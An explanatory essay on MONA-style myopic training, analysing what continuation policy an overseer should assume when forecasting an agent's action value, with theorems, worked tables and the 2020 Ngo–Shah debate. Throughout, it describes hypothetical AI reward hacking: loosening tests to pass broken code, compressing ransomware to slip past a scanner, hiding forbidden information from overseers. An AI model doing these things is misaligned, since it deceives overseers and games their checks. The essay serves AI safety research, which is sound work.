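# What an Overseer Should Assume Happens Next When Forecasting the Value of an AI Agent's Action

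## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the *agent*, by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Some AI safety researchers have proposed giving each action a separate score that includes a forecast of how much the action will help later. The *overseer*, which is the person, team or model that scores the agent during training, makes this *value forecast* before seeing the action's consequences.

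Such a forecast requires an assumption about what happens after the action, because how much a first step helps depends on the steps after it, and those depend on who takes them. Half a mathematical proof, for example, is far more useful to someone who can finish it than to someone who can't. An overseer could assume that a human takes over after the scored action, that the agent continues to behave as it does now, that some fixed model finishes the job, or that every later step goes as well as possible. The same action can get a different score under each assumption, and since the agent learns from the scores, the choice of assumption affects how it learns to behave.

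### Reward now and reward later

The standard description of a task has only a few parts. A *state* is the situation the agent faces, an *action* is one of the things it can do there, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. After each action the environment moves to a new state and the training system records a *reward*, which is a single number. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some point to the end of the task. Many set-ups shrink later rewards by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so that the return from step 0 is

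r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes this as choosing, in each state, the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, where "value" means the rewards that the agent's own policy will go on to collect. An action that earns no immediate reward can therefore still be good if it leads to a large reward ten steps later, which is how a chess program can learn to sacrifice a piece.

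The agent can learn worse things the same way. The *measured reward*, which is the score the training system records, may differ from what the overseer values, and an agent that exploits the difference is *reward hacking*. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user instead of telling the truth, from *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high return.

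Their hypothetical case of the multi-step kind concerns an agent that learns to make money by using a computer. It stumbles on ransomware, and a scanner on outgoing code catches it. If developers then train the agent against the scanner with ordinary reinforcement learning, it may learn to compress the malicious code before sending it. Compressing a file earns nothing by itself, but training reinforces it because ordinary reinforcement learning gives credit for a later profit to the earlier actions that made it possible.

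### Training one step at a time

*Myopic training* stops that flow of credit. It reinforces each action only by that action's own immediate score:

choose the action a that maximizes r(s, a)

This amounts to setting γ to zero, so the value of the compression step includes only its immediate reward and not the later profit.

Unfortunately, honest preparation such as reading the documentation before writing the code also earns no immediate reward. An agent that learns from immediate rewards alone therefore has no reason to prefer a sensible first step to a useless one. David Lindner, a co-author of *MONA*, told Filan, the host of the AXRP podcast, that the immediate reward for intermediate steps will often be zero because the agent has not achieved anything yet.

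Myopic training may still produce some far-sighted behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn by predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and yet produce coherent paragraphs, and they accept that plain myopic training is sometimes good enough. But a developer who wants an agent to do long tasks well, and wants some say in how it does them, needs the overseer to supply the foresight that myopic training lacks.

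This is what MONA does. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the objective is

choose the action a that maximizes r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the *approval*, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Both terms belong to the current step, and training adds nothing from later steps. The approval can come from a hand-written rule, a model fitted to human preferences, another AI system, or something as laborious as a prediction market or a research project. Farquhar and colleagues' main restriction is that the approval should not depend on observing what the action led to. They also describe a variant that counts the immediate rewards of the next M steps before adding the approval, which lets a developer choose a point between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning.

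"Myopic" here describes the training, which removes the agent's incentive to set something up now in order to collect a reward later. The agent may still think more than one step ahead, and may well need to reason about the distant future to work out which action the overseer will approve of.

### The value of an action

Reinforcement learning already has a notation for "how much good will follow from this action":

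Q^μ(s, a) = the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy μ at every step afterwards

The superscript μ is the *continuation policy*, the way of acting that the forecast assumes for every step after the one under evaluation. Different continuation policies can give different values for the same action in the same state, and the state and action don't determine which value to use.

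An invented two-step task illustrates this. An agent has to deliver a working program and can begin in one of three ways. The *plain* action applies a standard fix, after which the result hardly depends on who completes the work. The *set-up* action loosens the project's automatic tests. Whoever continues can then exploit the loose tests by submitting code that passes them without working, or can finish honestly after wasting some time. The *ambitious* action restructures the whole program, which leads to a very good result if whoever finishes it has the skill and a bad one otherwise. The first step gives no reward and there is no discounting, so the return equals the reward at the end.

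| First action | What happens at the second step | Measured reward | Worth to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Anyone finishes | 6 | 6 |
| Set-up | The finisher exploits the loose tests | 10 | −5 |
| Set-up | The finisher works honestly | 4 | 4 |
| Ambitious | A skilled agent finishes | 9 | 9 |
| Ambitious | A human finishes | 3 | 3 |
| Ambitious | The untrained agent finishes | 2 | 2 |

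The value of the ambitious action is 9, 3 or 2, depending on what the overseer assumes happens next. Knowing every number in the table would not help the overseer choose between these values, because the question leaves that assumption out. It is like asking how long a journey takes without saying whether the traveller has a car.

This happens in the board game Go. Filan, who follows computer Go, described opening moves by Go programs that look wrong to a human player. The human tries the obvious refutation, and the program answers with a move the human had not considered. After two or three such exchanges, the opening starts to look better. But it may still be as bad as it first seemed for a player who would never find those answers.

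In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training procedure settles the question. The agent in training takes the later steps itself and the environment returns the rewards they earn, so μ is the agent's own policy by default. Myopic training removes this default, so an overseer who forecasts an action's consequences has to assume some μ, even if nobody writes down which.

The choice feeds directly into what the agent learns. In the theoretical appendix to *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues consider approval equal to the expected value of the next state under some given policy. Call that policy μ and leave discounting aside, and the two terms of the objective add up to

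r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a)

A perfectly trained myopic agent then picks the action with the highest Q^μ in every state, and by this measure it does at least as well as μ. Changing μ changes the training target, even if the task, the rewards and the overseer's competence stay the same.

It is easy to drop the superscript without noticing. In the interview, Filan made the fair point that MONA does the same thing as ordinary reinforcement learning if the approval is just "the Q-function of the actual reward function". But that phrase could refer to the Q-function of the current agent or that of the best possible agent, and these are different training signals as long as the agent falls short of the best.

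### Who continues, how the overseer knows, and what the score counts

Discussions of approval tend to run three separate choices together.

One choice is μ itself. Under a *takeover continuation*, a human, usually the overseer, finishes the task. Under a *current-agent continuation*, the agent in training keeps acting as it does now, so μ changes whenever training changes the agent. A *frozen continuation* hands the rest of the task to a model that no longer learns. An *ideal continuation* assumes that every later step goes as well as possible by some measure, which has to be specified. After the set-up action, the ideal continuation exploits the loose tests if the measure is measured reward, but finishes the task honestly if the measure is the overseer's values.

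The assumption about who continues the task is separate from how the overseer finds out what the continuation would achieve. The overseer can predict the result by thinking the rest of the task through, or someone can perform a *roll-out*, which means running the chosen policy from that point to the end, either in a simulator or in the real environment. For example, an overseer who is assumed to take over can either imagine completing the job or actually complete it. The two methods base the score on very different information, since a roll-out can register effects that the overseer never foresaw and still does not understand. Outside toy problems, nobody has an ideal agent to run, so an ideal continuation usually has to be predicted.

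These two choices are easy to confuse, even in careful conversation. Filan asked Lindner whether the one-step scheme meant imagining that the AI does something, "let's say I take over from there", and then judging how good a job the human would do. Lindner replied that it was not literally a takeover but more an evaluation of how good the step was, though in one version the human would take over and see how good the outcome is. Lindner's first description leaves μ unspecified. In the takeover version, μ is a human, but the overseer also observes the result instead of predicting it. Farquhar and colleagues likewise place six ways of building approval on a single scale of safety that mixes who continues with how much of the outcome the overseer sees.

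The remaining choice is which quantity to forecast. Suppose two forecasters examine the set-up action and agree in every detail about what comes next, including that the finisher will exploit the loose tests. One forecasts measured reward and reports 10. The other forecasts what the overseer values and reports −5. The first score encourages the action and the second discourages it, only because the forecasters chose different quantities.

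*MONA* uses the symbol r^A in both senses. When explaining the method, Farquhar and colleagues describe approval as the overseer's own estimate of future prospects, which they want to reflect whether a plan seems good to the overseer. In their proofs, however, they define it as the future sum of r^I, the reward that the environment supplies. The theorems are correct, but a guarantee of high return applies to measured reward, so it may not reassure the overseer if the environment's reward can be exploited.

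### The origin in approval-directed agents

Farquhar and colleagues trace the idea behind their approval term to a 2014 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, available as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. Christiano imagines an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasts this with goal-directed agents, which choose actions for their outcomes. He argues that if Hugh judges carelessly, Arthur will be a lacklustre assistant but probably not an actively hostile one.

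The essay says only that Hugh should rate one action higher than another if he expects it to have better consequences. It never says who acts after the rated action. Its main worked example doesn't raise this question, because Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that may collapse, and the result of that decision arrives at once. The essay also mentions chess, observing that an optimal agent would make moves that are actually good and not merely moves that Hugh thinks are good. But whether a chess move is good depends on how somebody plays the rest of the game, and the essay doesn't say who that is.

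Some passages in Christiano's essay come close to giving a continuation policy. Hugh should sometimes have Arthur consult the real Hugh before proceeding, which involves a human in the later steps but doesn't have him finish the task. Christiano also argues that if Hugh is coherent, a series of steps he rates highly adds up to behaviour he would approve of. This seems to assume that Hugh would also rate the later steps highly, and is perhaps the nearest the essay gets to such a policy. On prediction and observation, the essay is more permissive than *MONA*, since it lists "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources Hugh might hypothetically use.

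A follow-up essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, restates the rule with a function V(a), the extent to which the human operator would consider action a good "upon reflection". Christiano says that formally defining V requires formally defining the operator and reflection. He does not list the policy that acts next, though V(a) may depend on it just as much for any task longer than one step.

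## Theory: a continuation that stays fixed during training

The easiest case to analyse is a continuation policy μ that stays fixed during training. A frozen model is exactly fixed. A human who takes over is roughly fixed, as long as their skill at the task doesn't change much during training. An ideal continuation is also fixed, because the best way to finish a task doesn't depend on how far the agent's training has progressed.

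With a fixed μ, the correct score for an action in a given state stays the same throughout training, so a developer could collect examples of actions with their scores and fit the agent to them by supervised learning. If training works perfectly, so that the agent takes the action with the highest Q^μ in every state, how good is that agent?

### At least as good as the assumed finisher

A perfectly trained myopic agent does at least as well as μ by measured reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for an expert policy, from any starting state, but the proof doesn't depend on the policy being expert, so it also holds for a mediocre frozen model. It uses the policy improvement theorem, which they take from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. *Policy improvement* means replacing a policy with one that takes, in each state, the action with the highest value when the old policy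 continues afterwards. A perfectly trained myopic agent is exactly such a replacement for μ.

Write V^μ(s) for the expected return from following μ from state s onwards, and π for the trained agent's policy. Start with a single step. The action that μ would take is one of the actions open to the agent, and the agent picks whichever has the highest Q^μ, so

Q^μ(s, π(s)) ≥ V^μ(s)

If the agent takes one step and μ takes the remaining steps, the expected return is at least as high as if μ had taken every step.

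That step leads to a new state s′, where the same inequality holds. So instead of handing over at s′, let the agent take another step and hand over after that. This can't lower the expected return either. Keep postponing the handover, one step at a time, until it falls at the end of the task. By then the agent has done all the work itself, and no postponement has cost anything:

V^μ(s) ≤ (agent for one step, then μ) ≤ (agent for two steps, then μ) ≤ … ≤ V^π(s)

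A task with no end needs discounting, which makes a very late handover almost irrelevant.

The overseer scores each step as if μ were about to take over, but the agent always takes the next action itself. If anything, this makes the forecasts too low, because the agent's actual expected return is at least as high as the score of its first action.

If the continuation μ is optimal, the agent is optimal too, because it does at least as well as μ and no policy can beat V^μ. Farquhar and colleagues prove this separately and treat it as an existence proof that, with good enough approval, myopic training can find the best policy for any task.

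They call imitation a "0-step" improvement, because a perfect imitator of μ earns exactly V^μ. The myopic agent gets one step of improvement and, with μ fixed, stops there. If the forecasts tracked the changing agent instead, each improved policy could be improved again. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with its longer horizon, will typically earn more measured reward than either method. But the return need not rise steadily as the horizon grows. In a small decision problem that Farquhar and colleagues construct, an agent that optimizes one step ahead earns 91 and one that optimizes two steps ahead earns −91, because the opening that looks better over two steps leads to a bad outcome later.

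### What the guarantee needs

The proof requires exact forecasts. If each forecast is only within ε of the true Q^μ, the overseer might overrate the chosen action by ε and underrate μ's action by ε. Each postponement of the handover can then reduce the expected reward by up to 2ε, and a task of T steps can lose up to 2εT compared with μ. With errors of up to 0.1 and fifty steps, the loss can reach 10 points, the highest reward in the two-step programming task of the previous section. The loss is this large only if the errors favour a bad action at every step. Errors smaller than half the gap between the best action and the next best don't change the agent's choice.

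There is little evidence on how exact a forecast has to be in practice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced exact approval with approval from a trained classifier, in a small grid world where the agent can cheat by blocking a camera. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with exact approval. Heath attributes the shortfall to too little optimization. That seems right, since the best run had 1,536 training steps, while the 99.9% comes from the original team's released results, after about a million. If so, we can learn very little from the comparison about the quality of the forecasts.

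The guarantee covers only measured reward, so that reward must also match what the overseer wants. In the programming task, a myopic agent trained on exact forecasts of ideal play loosens the tests and then exploits them. It collects a measured reward of 10, consistent with the theorem, but the result is worth −5 to the overseer.

### One task under two continuations

The table below uses the same task to show how each assumption affects the agent's first step. The takeover column assumes that the human finishes the task honestly. The ideal continuation has one column for each measure of "well".

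| First action | Takeover | Ideal, by measured reward | Ideal, by the overseer's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: apply the standard fix | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Set-up: loosen the tests | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Ambitious: restructure the program | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| What the agent learns to do first | Plain | Set-up | Ambitious |

Under the takeover continuation, the agent applies the standard fix and earns 6. It matches a human who would also have started with the standard fix, and earns 2 more than a human who would have loosened the tests and then worked honestly for 4, so the theorem holds in both cases.

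But an honest 9 was available. The takeover forecast gives restructuring a 3 because that is the most the human could get after it. Reaching the 9 requires departing from the human's way of working at both steps, and the forecast evaluates only one departure at a time. Restructuring on its own therefore looks like a mistake, and the agent never finds out whether it is skilled enough to get the 9.

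The takeover forecast also protects the overseer this way. Loosening the tests and then exploiting them is another pair of departures from what the human would do, and its score falls from 10 to 4 under the forecast. The score for restructuring falls from 9 to 3. Both plans lose six points because the forecast values groundwork by what the human would do with it, not by what the agent could do with it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this tradeoff, ranking a forecast of this kind among the safest ways to build approval. They also call it the most restrictive and "likely too conservative", because the overseer has to be able to complete the entire plan to approve of it.

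How much this limits performance depends on which part of a task is hard. Lindner told Filan that students often propose research ideas that he recognizes as great but would not have come up with himself. If coming up with the idea is the hard part and a competent human can carry on from there, one step of improvement may make the agent much better than the human. It helps less if only the agent could follow up on the idea.

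A borderline case is the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. Filan was less sure. He thought a 5-dan amateur, who is a good player but far below professionals, would not have valued the move highly, though a top professional of the time might have. He proposed training a Go program with a 5-dan amateur's value function as its approval, to see how far past that level it gets. The experiment would measure how much one step of improvement is worth when μ is a fixed, moderately skilled human.

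An ideal continuation avoids undervaluing groundwork, but it can overvalue groundwork that the agent can't yet build on. The overseer scores restructuring at 9, so the agent restructures. The theorem assumes that the agent is also perfectly trained in the later states. An agent that has learned the first step but not the second ends up with 2, when the plain action would have given it 6. The forecast doesn't correct this, because the value of restructuring *if everything afterwards goes as well as possible* is still 9, however often the agent fails to finish. The loss lasts until the agent learns to finish, and it is permanent if the agent lacks the ability.

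Both costs come out of one identity. Let ρ be the policy that really takes the later steps, and suppose that the forecast based on μ leads the agent to take action a instead of action b. Define g(x) = Q^ρ(s, x) − Q^μ(s, x), the amount by which the real finisher outdoes the assumed one after action x. Then the agent's loss is

Q^ρ(s, b) − Q^ρ(s, a) = [g(b) − g(a)] − [Q^μ(s, a) − Q^μ(s, b)]

For the untrained agent under the ideal continuation, a is restructuring and b is the standard fix, so g(a) = 2 − 9 = −7 and g(b) = 0. The loss is 7 − 3 = 4. For a skilled agent under the takeover continuation, a is the standard fix and b is restructuring, so g(a) = 0 and g(b) = 9 − 3 = 6. The loss is 6 − 3 = 3.

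Only the difference between g(a) and g(b) matters. If the agent falls short of the assumed finisher by the same amount whatever it does first, assuming the wrong finisher does no harm. It does harm when some first steps require much more skill later than others, as the first steps of ambitious plans usually do.

A takeover forecast can also allow a hack by accident. If the plain action is removed from the task, the forecast rates loosening the tests above restructuring, 4 against 3, because a human could still finish the job honestly after loosening them. But the agent takes the second step, and it exploits the tests because doing so yields 10 immediately, while honest work yields 4. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and argue that stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than optimizing to find one. That is plausible for elaborate hacks, which need many steps to line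 up by luck, but less so for short ones.

Everything said about the human finisher applies to a frozen model, with the model's habits in place of the human's. If the frozen model would exploit loose tests, the set-up action scores 10 again, so the agent has a reason to set up the exploit for the frozen model to carry out.

### The 2020 dispute over myopic training

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo published the essay "Arguments against myopic training". Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, and Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, disagreed with parts of it in the discussion that followed. *MONA* cites the essay as a challenge to its approach. Much of the disagreement depends on which continuation the overseer assumes.

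Ngo compares two agents. One learns by ordinary reinforcement learning from a reward function R. The other learns myopically, and its approval is the optimal Q-function of R, meaning the value of each action if every later step maximizes R. Both agents do best by working out which actions lead to high reward later. So the two kinds of training favour the same behaviour, including the same long-range planning, and Ngo sees no reason to expect the myopic one to be safer. He adds a converse. Any approval function M(s, a) at all is the optimal Q-function of some reward function, namely

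R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

Farquhar and colleagues use the theorem about ideal continuations to show that a myopic agent can be as good as an ordinary one. Ngo argues that it can also be just as bad. In the programming task, both agents loosen the tests and exploit them. Ngo is therefore right when the forecast assumes an ideal continuation by measured reward, because the forecast reintroduces the multi-step optimization that myopic training removes from the learning algorithm.

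The converse can't show by itself that a given approval signal is dangerous, because even an approval function drawn at random is the optimal Q-function of some reward, as another participant in the discussion observed. The takeover scores also have an equivalent reward, which the formula gives if there is no discounting and the second step is scored by its measured reward. The best second step after loosening the tests earns 10, so the equivalent reward for loosening them is 4 − 10 = −6. For restructuring it is 3 − 9 = −6, and for the standard fix it is 6 − 6 = 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning on this new reward does learn the standard fix. But the task's own reward was zero at the first step, while the new one includes a penalty of 6 for each first step that the agent could exploit better than the human would. A developer would have to make the takeover forecasts first to set those penalties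 correctly.

Ngo also argues that competition would push overseers towards forecasting outcomes anyway. To train an agent that can rival ordinarily trained ones, the overseer has to foresee the results of the agent's actions. A simple program can tell who won a game of Go, but he estimates that having to judge the merit of each move before AlphaGo had been trained to that level would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. An overseer who could make such judgments would in effect be evaluating long-term outcomes, and could be fooled by the outcomes they imagined.

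Ngo's example is an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book, including the propaganda, and is swayed by it to score the paragraph a little higher. Ngo argues that an overseer whose foresight was too vague for this to happen also couldn't supervise the building of a rocket, where the right choice of nuts and bolts depends on details months ahead.

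The novel example doesn't quite fit an ideal continuation, because the overseer imagines what this particular agent will go on to write. It would fit if the novel were judged by sales and propaganda sold well. Under a takeover continuation, the overseer would imagine writing the remaining chapters personally, presumably without the propaganda, but would then undervalue any opening that only a better novelist could use. Ngo therefore establishes a reason to move away from the takeover continuation, and that reason gets stronger as the agent becomes more skilled.

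Shah conceded that myopic training need not produce short-sighted thinking, and that one can convert perfect approval into perfect reward. But he argued that small errors in a reward function can create an incentive for catastrophe, while small errors in approval probably won't. He pointed to a well-known boat-racing agent that learned to drive in circles because circling earned points. A human approving individual actions would not have approved of the circling.

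Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the overseer approves of actions to the extent that they lead to more berries, the agent learns to gain power over its surroundings, just as it would if it were rewarded for berries. Shah replied that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove.

Ngo and Shah seem to have had different forecasts in mind. The programming task's reward has one wrong entry, the 10 for exploiting loose tests. An ideal forecast by measured reward carries that error back to the first step, where loosening the tests scores 10. In a longer task, it would carry the error back to every action leading to the exploit. A takeover forecast doesn't carry the error back and still gives loosening the tests a 4, as does an ideal forecast by the overseer's own valuation. Ngo's berry approval does carry errors back.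 Shah's claim holds for approval that reflects what the overseer thinks of the whole plan, but it fails for ideal forecasts by measured reward.

Shah also argued that the overseer may be more capable than the agent. An overseer can get help from AI systems, for example by splitting a question among many assistants or by judging a debate between two of them. The agent could then surpass unaided humans without surpassing its overseer. Shah accepted that overseers who train an agent more intelligent than themselves would probably have to judge actions by their consequences.

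If the overseer really is more capable, takeover forecasts no longer undervalue much groundwork, and Ngo's competitive pressure weakens. But the agent may then start work it can't finish. If the assisted overseer could finish the restructured program for a value of 9 and the agent could only achieve 2, the takeover forecast would be 9, and the agent would start the program. With a capable enough overseer, a takeover forecast is nearly the same as an ideal forecast by the overseer's valuation, and it has the same weakness.

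Hubinger objected on different grounds. In the scheme he favoured, called *imitative amplification*, the assisted overseer produces its own answer, and training penalizes the model for how far its answer is from the overseer's. Nobody judges how effective the model's action will be, so the model can't gain by choosing an action whose imagined consequences would sway a judge. Ngo called this a reasonable point, though he didn't expect imitation to compete with other methods.

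The objection does show that an agent can acquire far-sighted behaviour without anyone forecasting what follows from its actions under any continuation, because the overseer's answer already contains the foresight. But imitation gives up the one step of improvement, since a perfect imitator earns only V^μ. The mismatch in skill also affects imitation. If the overseer restructures the program because the overseer can finish the restructuring, an agent that copies the first step but can't copy the second ends up with 2. Some imitation-learning methods deal with this by scoring each of the learner's actions on what an expert could still achieve after it, which amounts to a takeover forecast.

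Five years later, Filan raised Ngo's argument with Lindner, who agreed that a policy with harmful long-term plans can be optimal under myopic training but doubted that training would find it. Training moves from one policy to a slightly better one nearby, and in his view Ngo's story starts with a model that is already planning against its overseer.

Filan answered with a story, which he admitted was unrealistic, in which small local steps are enough to cause harm. An AI makes chemicals for a human to evaluate, and one batch happens to leave people slightly woozy and agreeable. The evaluator imagines giving that batch a thumbs-up later, takes this as a good sign, and gives it a thumbs-up now. Each slightly more toxic batch then scores a little higher. Lindner raised no objection to the story's logic and questioned only how often the world would work that way.

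They did agree that the danger arises when an overseer foresees a plan's high reward but not what is wrong with the way the AI would get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't encourage the plan, and one who foresees both the reward and the problem will reject it. Lindner found it hard to imagine a person who thinks a plan through making this mistake. Filan suggested a case in which the AI sets up another optimizer, such as a computer program or a company, and the overseer knows only that it will meet its target.

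An overseer who assumes ideal play by measured reward is in this position from the start. The assumption fixes how high the reward will be but not how to get it, so the overseer can correctly forecast 10 for the set-up action without having thought about loose tests.

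## Theory: the current agent as the continuation

An overseer who has watched the agent work may naturally assume that it will carry on in the same way. Under this current-agent continuation, μ is the agent itself, so the correct scores change whenever training changes the agent. Training can therefore go beyond the single step of improvement that a fixed μ allows, because each improved agent becomes the baseline for another improvement.

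### From one-step updates to a complete plan

Training can be divided into rounds, starting with the untrained agent π₀. In round one, the overseer forecasts the value of each action assuming π₀ chooses every later action, and training produces π₁, which takes the action with the highest forecast value in every state. Round two repeats this with π₁ in place of π₀ to produce π₂, and so on. This alternation between forecasting and training is *policy iteration*, a standard way to compute the best policy for a task.

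Suppose a task has T steps, the forecasts are exact, and each round of training makes the agent take the highest-scoring action in every state at every step. Then after k rounds the agent's last k decisions are optimal from any state, so after T rounds all its decisions are optimal.

Start with the very last decision. Nothing follows it, so its score is its immediate reward, and one round of training is enough to get it right. Now suppose that k rounds have made the last k decisions optimal. In the next round, the overseer scores the decision just before them on the assumption that the agent will go on acting as it does now, which for those k steps means acting optimally. The score is therefore the best return available after that action:

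Q^πₖ(s, a) = Q*(s, a), when k steps remain after a

Q* is the value of an action if every later step is optimal. The agent picks the action with the highest Q*, so this decision becomes optimal too. The last k decisions stay optimal because their scores are also based on optimal later steps. Each round adds at least one optimal decision, so the whole policy is optimal after at most T rounds.

Every update here is myopic. The agent only compares the current scores of the available actions, and later rewards affect it only through the overseer's forecasts. If the overseer forecasts measured reward, the agent still ends up with the highest possible measured reward, which is the objective of ordinary reinforcement learning.

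Stopping early doesn't fully avoid this. The postponed-handover argument for fixed continuations shows that π₁ does at least as well as a planner who takes the best possible next step and then lets π₀ finish. Applying the argument again to π₁, then to π₂, and so on, shows that after k rounds of myopic training the agent does at least as well as a planner who chooses the next k steps perfectly and then hands over to the untrained agent.

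The programming task has two steps and takes two rounds. Suppose the untrained agent exploits loose tests one time in ten. The forecasts for its first step are then 6 for the standard fix, 4.6 for loosening the tests and 2 for restructuring. In round one the agent learns to begin with the standard fix. For the second step, it learns to exploit the tests after loosening them, because that earns 10 and honest work earns 4, and to finish skilfully after restructuring, if it can. In round two the forecasts are 6, 10 and 9, so the agent loosens the tests.

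Farquhar and colleagues accept this conclusion for one version of approval. They say that if the overseer has the agent finish the task in a perfect simulator and scores the consequences, the incentives are similar to those of regular reinforcement learning.

### When loosening the tests starts to pay

Training is usually more gradual than these rounds. Let p be the chance that the agent exploits the tests once it has loosened them. The set-up action is then worth

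10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

by measured reward, and

−5p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 9p

by the overseer's own valuation.

| Chance of exploiting, p | Set-up, by measured reward | Set-up, by the overseer's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 1/3 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 7 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | −5 |

The standard fix stays at 6 throughout, and restructuring stays at 2 as long as the agent hasn't learned to finish it. If the overseer forecasts measured reward, loosening the tests becomes the best first action once p exceeds 1/3.

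Myopic training can push p past that point without any planning. Exploiting tests that are already loose is a single-step reward hack, and training reinforces it whenever the agent happens to be in that situation. As p rises, so does the forecast value of loosening the tests, and eventually the agent, which has already learned to exploit loose tests, starts to loosen them itself.

This happens only if the overseer learns that the agent now exploits loose tests and forecasts a score that the exploit raises. If the overseer never finds out, the forecast stays at 4.6 whatever p is, and the agent keeps to the standard fix. If the overseer finds out but forecasts what they themselves value, the score for loosening the tests falls towards −5 as the agent's habit gets worse.

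Farquhar and colleagues expect that one kind of approval will often be the right choice, and they say they used it in their main experiments. The overseer predicts how useful an action is, assuming that the agent will continue, but "without observing what actions the agent takes". The forecast therefore assumes that the current agent continues, even though the overseer doesn't know what that agent does. Farquhar and colleagues consider this quite safe, because the overseer approves of an action only insofar as they can see why it helps. But an overseer is unlikely to stay uninformed through a long training run, because they will probably have read transcripts from earlier weeks by the time they score later actions.

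The overseer can also have others do the forecasting. Farquhar and colleagues discuss using a prediction market, with the example of an agent that summarizes loan applications. The agent is supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, even though including it would help the agent score well on the final decision. Traders might notice that the agent has hidden the nationality in the summary's wording and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the overseer wouldn't want this. The overseer would then reward the agent without learning about the hack.

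Forecasting the overseer's valuation also has a weakness, because the −5 assumes that the overseer recognizes the damage. An overseer who sees only that the tests pass will value the result at about 10 and will again forecast 4 + 6p. But when the overseer does recognize the damage, assuming that the current agent continues can be safer than assuming a takeover. If the standard fix is unavailable, an overseer who forecasts a takeover narrowly prefers loosening the tests to restructuring, while one who knows that this agent will exploit the tests rates loosening them at −5 and restructuring at 2.

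### Labels that go stale

Old scores stay correct when the continuation is fixed, but not when it is the current agent and that agent changes. A score of 4.6 for loosening the tests is then correct for an agent with p = 0.1 but wrong for its successors. This nonstationarity is awkward because an overseer's scores take a lot of work to produce, so developers often collect a stock of them and fit a *reward model*, which predicts the score the overseer would give to a new action.

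A reward model fitted to scores gathered throughout training learns something like their average. Suppose the overseer scored the set-up action equally often for four successive versions of the agent, with p at 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The correct measured-reward forecasts were 4.6, 6.4, 8.2 and 10. The reward model predicts their average, 7.3, which is wrong for all four versions.

The average is the action's value if one of the agent's past versions, picked at random, finishes the task. Nobody chose this continuation, and it usually differs between actions because an action's scores come mostly from the versions that took it often. If the agent tried restructuring only in its first week, when it was less skilled, the model's score for restructuring reflects how well those early versions finished the task, while its score for the standard fix reflects every version. Comparing the two scores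 is then a poor way to tell which action is better for the current agent.

Stale labels slow down a hack when the overseer forecasts measured reward, because they keep the forecast at 7.3 rather than 10. They are more dangerous when the overseer forecasts the overseer's own valuation. If nine labels come from an agent with p = 0.1 and one comes from an agent with p = 1, the average is 2.29, which is above the 2 for restructuring. The agent therefore loosens the tests if the standard fix is unavailable, even though its current version will then do damage worth −5.

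There is hardly any experimental evidence on this. Heath's learned approval score is one classifier's predicted probability that the agent will behave as intended minus another's predicted probability that it will hack. Signs of an approaching hack lower the score, so it is closer to the overseer's valuation than to measured reward. Heath leaves approval based on outcomes under the AI's own policy to future work.

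### How often to refresh a frozen copy

A developer can compromise by freezing a copy of the agent, having the overseer forecast as if that copy will finish the task, and replacing the copy from time to time. The correct scores don't change between replacements, so the developer can safely pool labels from that period. But each replacement starts another round of policy iteration. The table assumes that the overseer forecasts measured reward and that training has time to converge between replacements.

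| Schedule | Old labels | Rounds of improvement | What the agent learns to do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never refresh | Stay correct | One | Apply the standard fix |
| Refresh rarely | Stay correct until the next refresh | One more for each refresh | Apply the standard fix, then loosen the tests after one refresh |
| Refresh at every update | Go stale immediately | Improvement continues throughout training | Loosen the tests once p exceeds 1/3 |

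Full optimization of a T-step task takes at most T − 1 refreshes. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee a safety margin for long tasks. Even in a thousand-step task, a hack can appear after a single refresh if it requires just two new decisions and the agent's existing habits supply the rest. Deep Q-learning, a standard method of ordinary reinforcement learning, also computes its training targets from a frozen copy that it refreshes at intervals, yet it can still learn long plans.

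Refreshing the copy infrequently gives the overseer a chance to inspect the agent before copying it, and to reject it if it exploits loose tests. This helps only if the overseer can spot the exploit, and MONA is meant to work without that ability.

The case for refreshing rarely gets weaker if the overseer forecasts their own valuation. If the standard fix is again removed and the untrained agent is frozen as the continuation, the forecasts are 3.1 for loosening the tests and 2 for restructuring, so the agent loosens the tests. At the second step it exploits them for the immediate 10. Without a refresh, it keeps doing this for the rest of training, which is worth −5 to the overseer each time. One refresh lowers the score for loosening the tests to −5, and the agent switches to restructuring. Frequent refreshing therefore speeds up hacks when the overseer forecasts measured reward, but catches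 them sooner when the overseer forecasts something the hack makes worse.

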